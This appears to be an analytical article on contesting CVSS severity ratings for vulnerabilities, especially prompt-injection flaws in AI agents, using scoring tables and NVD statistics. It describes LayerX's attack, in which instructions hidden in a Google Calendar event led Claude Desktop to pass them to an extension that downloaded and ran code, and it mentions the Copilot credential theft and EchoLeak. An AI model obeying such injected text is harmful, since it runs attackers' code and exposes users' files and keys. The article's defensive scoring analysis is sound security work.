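The XWiki maintainer questioned FIRST's treatment of browsers while trying to fill in the v4.0 metrics. The forum thread, *Subsequent system impact/changed scope in CVSS calculation for security advisories*, concerns two kinds of flaw that were already difficult to score in v3.1.

One is code execution on the server, which the maintainer had treated as a Scope change under v3. But in a v4.0 example about Spring4Shell, a flaw in a web application framework, FIRST treats the whole web server as one system and counts no harm beyond it. The maintainer proposed doing the same for XWiki, unless the flaw also let the attacker run scripts in visitors' browsers. Those scripts would add Low ratings for subsequent systems, but the score wouldn't change if the flaw already gave the attacker control of the server.

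The other is cross-site scripting, where the boundary matters much more. FIRST's example is a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing product. FIRST rates the harm to the browser as Low and finds no direct effect on SharePoint's confidentiality. The maintainer couldn't understand these ratings because, according to the flaw's description, an attacker could read restricted content and use the victim's identity to change permissions and delete content. XWiki's developers had assumed a High impact for such flaws.

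For a stored script that requires an ordinary login and Passive user interaction, FIRST's approach gives a score of 5.1, while rating all three impacts on the website High gives 8.6. The scores would differ by the same amount for an assistant that copies a malicious script into a summary on Mara's internal web page.

The maintainer's objection is well founded. Content that the script reads or deletes through the victim's account belongs to the website, so the harm should count under VC and VI. Rating them Low would not change the score of 5.1, so a scorer has to decide whether the harm is High. High is reasonable if the script can run in an administrator's session and change anyone's permissions, but Low is better if it can only alter the text of one page.

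## Contesting a Critical rating

People who dispute a Critical rating are often arguing about both whether the finding is a vulnerability and which metric values fit it. CVSS can help only with the second question, because it assumes there is a flaw to score.

### What finders, vendors and bounty programmes claim

Finders usually argue that if injected text made an agent run commands or reveal a key, it should be rated at least as severe as an ordinary flaw with the same result. Vendors who refuse a rating tend to reply that prompt injection alone isn't a vulnerability, because models follow text and the user decided what the agent could do. GitHub made roughly this argument when it called a credential theft from its Copilot agent an "architectural limitation". Both sides also have a stake in the rating, since a higher severity can bring the finder a larger reward and the vendor worse publicity.

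The vendors' position is right for an injection that has no effect on security, such as one that only makes a chatbot write a rude poem. Microsoft's severity scale similarly excludes a manipulated response that only the attacker sees. But the position is wrong when an attacker can make an agent send out private mail or run commands. The model's weakness is then only the means of attack, and the scorer should rate the harm as they would for any other vulnerability.

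Bounty programmes add their own rules. GitHub doesn't use CVSS to set rewards, and Intigriti accepts a Scope change only if the attacker gains a higher level of authorisation. A finder can therefore be right about the CVSS score and still not get the severity they asked for, so they should check which scale the programme uses before objecting.

### LayerX's 10.0 for Claude Desktop Extensions

In February 2026, the browser security company LayerX published an attack on Anthropic's Claude Desktop assistant and gave it the maximum score of 10.0. Anthropic declined to fix it.

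Claude Desktop Extensions are MCP servers that a user can install with one click and that run on the user's computer without a sandbox. According to LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*, a researcher put instructions to download and run code in a Google Calendar event, then asked Claude to check the latest events and "take care of it". Claude passed the instructions from the calendar to another extension, which ran the code.

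LayerX argues that calendar text should never reach a tool that runs commands unless the user has given informed consent at least once. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix* reports that Anthropic called the finding outside its "current threat model" because users choose which servers to install and what to let them do. A spokesperson added that the attack requires the victim to have allowed the tools to run without asking first.

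Expert Insights' *Claude Desktop Extensions Expose Over 10,000 Users To RCE Vulnerability* quotes Michael Bell of Suzu Labs, who said the 10.0 score "needs context" because the attack depends on a particular combination of extensions.

Neither of these objections changes the base score much. FIRST tells scorers to assume the configuration an attack needs, as long as that configuration is reasonable, and the product offers this one. Anthropic advises users to be as careful with MCP servers as with other third-party software, which isn't a warning against this setup. Bell's point concerns how many people are at risk, which a base score doesn't measure.

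There are better objections to the 10.0. LayerX's report gives no vector for the score, but an advisory by Monachus Solutions (2026) includes one that produces it. That vector describes a low-complexity network attack that needs no login or user action, with Scope Changed and all three impacts High.

User Interaction should be Required because LayerX's demonstration began with a request from the user, even though LayerX calls the attack zero-click. An ordinary request still counts as user interaction, as with EchoLeak.

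Scope should be Unchanged. The second extension exists to run commands on the user's computer, so it already had a path to the harmed files and programs. The lack of a sandbox, which LayerX stresses, makes the attack more dangerous, but it also removes the most plausible boundary the attack could have crossed. Scope depends on where the harm occurs, and the attack didn't harm the online calendar that supplied the text, so the remaining argument for Changed, that the calendar has its own access rules, fails.

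| Values in the v3.1 vector | Score |
|---|---|
| User Interaction None, Scope Changed | 10.0, Critical |
| User Interaction None, Scope Unchanged | 9.8, Critical |
| User Interaction Required, Scope Changed | 9.6, Critical |
| User Interaction Required, Scope Unchanged | 8.8, High |

Anthropic would have to successfully contest both metrics to bring the finding below Critical. Under v4.0, Passive user interaction and harm only to the vulnerable system give 8.7, also High. These scores are still serious and leave Anthropic's refusal open to criticism. One possible fix is for Claude Desktop to ask the user before it sends outside text to a tool that runs commands. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the researcher, Roy Paz, wants AI companies to set out who is responsible for securing each layer of these tools. That might settle whether such a finding counts as a vulnerability, but the parties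 would still have to agree on its metrics.

### How often people agree about Scope

Wunder and colleagues surveyed CVSS users, each of whom scored four of eight ordinary flaws. They analysed Scope for five of the flaws. The correct value, according to FIRST's examples, was Changed for two cross-site scripting flaws and Unchanged for a SQL injection and for flaws in Adobe Acrobat and Google Chrome.

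Scorers split 60/40 in favour of Unchanged whatever the right value was, so the majority was wrong about both cross-site scripting flaws, for which the right value was Changed. At that split, two scorers picked at random would agree on Scope about 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), barely more than the 50% expected if each had guessed at random. None of the five flaws reached 0.1 on the study's measure of agreement, where 1 is complete agreement.

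Participants were also inconsistent with their own earlier scores. Nine months later, 59 of them rescored two of their original flaws, mixed with two new ones. Of the 59, 68% put at least one flaw in a different severity band than before. The band changed in 51 of the 118 repeated scores (43%).

Years of experience with CVSS made no measurable difference to how well participants scored. Those who consulted FIRST's documents while scoring did better, but about 30% of participants had never read them. Only 58% chose Required for User Interaction when scoring a malicious script stored on a website, although FIRST's guidance explicitly calls for it. Scorers face much the same question when an employee's ordinary request triggers a prompt injection.

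The participants were volunteers who worked from short descriptions, and none of the flaws involved a language model. Prompt injection is probably no easier to score, since FIRST has published no v3.1 example of it. So if a second person chooses a different Scope value in a dispute, that is weak evidence that the first person was wrong. An argument from FIRST's definitions and examples should count for more.

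### What NVD changed when it disagreed

Before NVD stopped routinely rescoring flaws, NIST published comparisons of its values with those chosen by vendors. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for GitLab Inc* (2025) covers 40 records, in which NVD and GitLab chose the same value for 241 of the 320 metrics (75.3%).

GitLab and NVD disagreed most often about Privileges Required, in 20 records, followed by Confidentiality in 17, Attack Complexity and Integrity in 13 each, and Scope in only five. The Scope count is low because GitLab had marked most of the flaws Unchanged, and NVD accepted all of those ratings. NVD rejected a third of the 15 Changed ratings.

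NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Trend Micro, Inc* (2025) covers 29 records, with 78.9% agreement overall. NVD rejected three of Trend Micro's five Changed values. It rejected 12 in the July 2025 report on Microsoft, bringing the total across the three reports to 20 of 32. The vendors aren't a random sample, so this isn't a general rejection rate, but a vendor or finder who chose Changed couldn't count on NVD to agree.

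For each of these rejections, as for EchoLeak, NVD said it had identified no security boundary being crossed. That finding is limited by the available evidence, because analysts use only public material, according to NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process*. They can't take account of a boundary that a vendor describes only in a private report.

NVD accepted ten of GitLab's Changed values for Scope. In eight of those, NVD's final vector had User Interaction Required, Scope Changed, and Confidentiality and Integrity both Low. FIRST gives the same combination to a typical cross-site scripting flaw. These eight may well have been cross-site scripting flaws. If so, NVD's analysts accepted a Scope change mainly where FIRST had published an example of one.

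In all five GitLab cases, NVD rejected a Scope change and the score was higher, though a vendor might expect it to be lower. The scores below are calculated from the published vectors.

| Record | GitLab's score | GitLab's vector with only Scope changed to Unchanged | NVD's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-7586 | 4.1 | 2.7 | 7.5 |
| CVE-2024-9773 | 3.7 | 2.9 | 8.0 |
| CVE-2024-11129 | 6.3 | 5.3 | 7.5 |
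| CVE-2025-2867 | 4.4 | 3.7 | 6.5 |
| CVE-2025-8279 | 8.7 | 7.4 | 9.8 |

The last flaw became Critical even though NVD removed the Scope change. NVD lowered Attack Complexity because it found no race condition or similar obstacle, and raised Availability from None to High because the description listed "no limiting factors". When a description lacks details, NVD therefore assumes severe damage but no Scope change.

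In a more extreme case from the Trend Micro report, Trend Micro's vector for CVE-2025-31286 gives 4.6. NVD changed Scope from Unchanged to Changed and rated all three impacts High, which gives 9.0. A reviewer asked for a second opinion on Scope will probably look at the other seven metrics too.

### Fewer second opinions since April 2026

When NIST stopped routinely scoring flaws that already had a score, it also stopped trying to analyse every record. It now prioritises flaws that attackers are known to exploit, flaws in software the federal government uses, and flaws in "critical software" as defined by a 2021 executive order. NIST still lists the rest in the NVD, but labels them "Lowest Priority - not scheduled for immediate enrichment".

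Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026) lists the types of critical software, including operating systems, web browsers and remote access tools, but AI agents don't have their own category. A prompt injection flaw in a browser's assistant would probably qualify. A coding agent might not, although NIST also defines critical software by attributes such as direct or privileged access to computing resources, which many agents have.

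Even a priority record may not get a second score. According to NIST, its staff assign v3.1 metrics if nobody else has. They may also add their own score if they notice that CVSS guidelines or public information don't support the existing one, or if a user asks. So if EchoLeak appeared today, readers might see only Microsoft's score of 9.3.

This is a real loss for finders, but it matters less for accuracy, since NVD's analysts worked from public descriptions and seldom explained their choices in detail. When they disagreed with a score, readers at least knew it was open to question.

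Someone who wants a second opinion can email NVD, and staff will consider the request "as resources allow". A good request names the disputed metric and links to public evidence. NIST now reanalyses a changed record only if it knows the change materially affects its analysis, so a finder who publishes technical details after the first assessment should tell NVD about them.

A different procedure applies if the vendor denies that the finding is a vulnerability. NIST explains that a CVE record can carry a "DISPUTED" tag when the vendor or another authoritative body challenges its validity. The tag doesn't settle the CVSS score.

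These arrangements may change again. NIST asked the public 30 questions about modernising NVD, including how to use AI and automation, with answers due by 13 October (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*).

### OWASP's score for agents

Some people would rather replace or supplement CVSS than argue about it. OWASP, a software security non-profit, is developing the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) for agents. It released version 0.8 on 19 March (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*).

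AIVSS starts from a v4.0 score and adds points for features that make an agent more dangerous. The scorer rates ten features, such as autonomy, access to tools and memory between sessions, as 0, 0.5 or 1, and adds them up. OWASP then uses two formulas:

Uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of features ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or no defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

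In OWASP's example of tool misuse, an attacker instructs an agent that can generate code, and it infects a company's internal systems. The CVSS v4.0 score is 9.4, and the ten features add up to 9. The uplift is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.97, or about 0.52. With no mitigation, the total is 9.92, which rounds to 9.9.

AIVSS can make a Critical rating much easier to reach. The calendar attack scores 8.7 under CVSS v4.0. If the ten features add up to 2, AIVSS adds 1.3 × 0.2 × 0.97, or 0.25, and the score rounds to 9.0. An agent gets those two points if it acts in production without human approval and lets ordinary language directly control its tools. Most agents that can run commands unattended would get both.

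The mitigation factor, by contrast, lowers the score. It multiplies the whole score, so a flaw with partial mitigation can't score above 8.3. The 9.9 in the example falls to 8.2, which is below the CVSS score it started from, even though OWASP describes that score as a floor. OWASP's definition of partial mitigation also includes defences that don't work reliably, so a vendor could avoid a Critical rating just by showing that it had one.

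An AIVSS score can also count the same connections twice. In the example, the agent's connections to internal systems support High ratings for subsequent systems in the CVSS vector, then raise the AIVSS score through the features for tools and for working with other agents. The effect is small at a base score of 9.4, but it would be larger for a flaw with a lower base score.

OWASP tells scorers not to average AIVSS scores or compare them directly with CVSS scores, and it calls the 0.67 provisional. AIVSS is useful as a list of features that a company could restrict, such as an agent's freedom to act without approval. It doesn't help much with a disputed CVSS rating, because a disagreement over the v4.0 impact ratings carries over into the AIVSS score.

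### Ratings without a CVSS score

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) produces an action, such as patching now or waiting for the next scheduled update, instead of a numerical score. The user answers a series of questions, and a decision tree leads from the answers to the action. Different organisations can reach different decisions about the same flaw. OWASP is working on a version for agents, to be used alongside AIVSS.

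SSVC can make an argument over 8.8 or 9.6 unnecessary for a company that only needs to decide when to patch. CISA's directive for federal agencies takes a similar approach. But SSVC doesn't determine how much a bounty programme should pay, and it can't satisfy a rule that sets a deadline by CVSS score. The finder and the vendor may therefore still have a reason to argue about the score.

*New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) covers a CVSS-style scale proposed in November by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The scale rates jailbreaks, which get a model to provide help it should refuse, by the capability they give, their scope and how easy they are to use. It isn't a substitute for scoring what a hijacked agent does to a user's files.

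Doubts about applying CVSS to attacks on language models predate these proposals. In 2024, Bahar and Wazan compared scores from CVSS and other systems for 56 such attacks and found that the scores varied little between attacks. However, language models did the scoring. Models have since made consistent mistakes about Scope (all eight tested by Feng and colleagues gave the same wrong answer), so the lack of variation may have come partly from the scorers, and the study is now mainly of historical interest.

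### Writing a justification

A justification should let a reviewer reject one value without guessing the reasons for the others. The template below uses the calendar attack as an example.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Vector and score | Version 3.1, with Attack Vector Network, Attack Complexity Low, Privileges Required None, User Interaction Required, Scope Unchanged and all three impacts High, which gives 8.8 |
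| What a fix would change | Claude Desktop, so that it asks before sending calendar text to a tool that runs commands |
| What governs its access | The operating system, through the user's permissions |
| What suffers harm, and what governs it | The user's files and programs, under the same operating system |
| Existing path | Yes, the user installed an extension that runs commands there |
| Configuration assumed | A calendar extension and a command extension, both allowed to run without asking |
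| What the user does | Asks Claude to deal with recent calendar events |
| What the test showed | Claude downloaded and ran the researcher's code |
| What remains unknown | How often the attack works, and how a stranger's event gets into the calendar |

The last row could affect the score. If the attacker needs an account at the victim's company to add the event, Privileges Required is Low and the score falls from 8.8 to 8.0. If the attack usually fails, Attack Complexity may be High, which alone would lower the score from 8.8 to 7.5.

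An objection should be just as specific. A vendor that argues "the user installed the tool" needs to connect that fact to a metric, for example by showing that its documentation already warned against the configuration. It also helps to work out which metrics decide the severity band. Changing the Scope value in LayerX's rating, but not the User Interaction value, lowers the score only from 10.0 to 9.8, which is still Critical.

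Double counting is the most common weakness in an argument for Changed Scope. Control of the host already makes all three impacts High, so it can't also justify a Scope change.

A justification can also fail because it assumes permissions that nobody checked. LayerX writes that extensions run with "full system privileges", while Anthropic told Infosecurity Magazine that their access depends on the user's permissions. An ordinary user may not be able to change protected system settings. The calendar attack can still merit three High ratings based on its effects on the user's own files and programs, but a finder who claims control of the whole machine should show which account ran the code.

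A Critical rating can also be contested if it depends on unproven later steps. LayerX lists stored credentials among the things an extension can reach. A finder who uses this to claim harm to a company's cloud account needs evidence for each step from the loss of the credentials to that harm. Otherwise, only the loss of the credentials counts toward the score.
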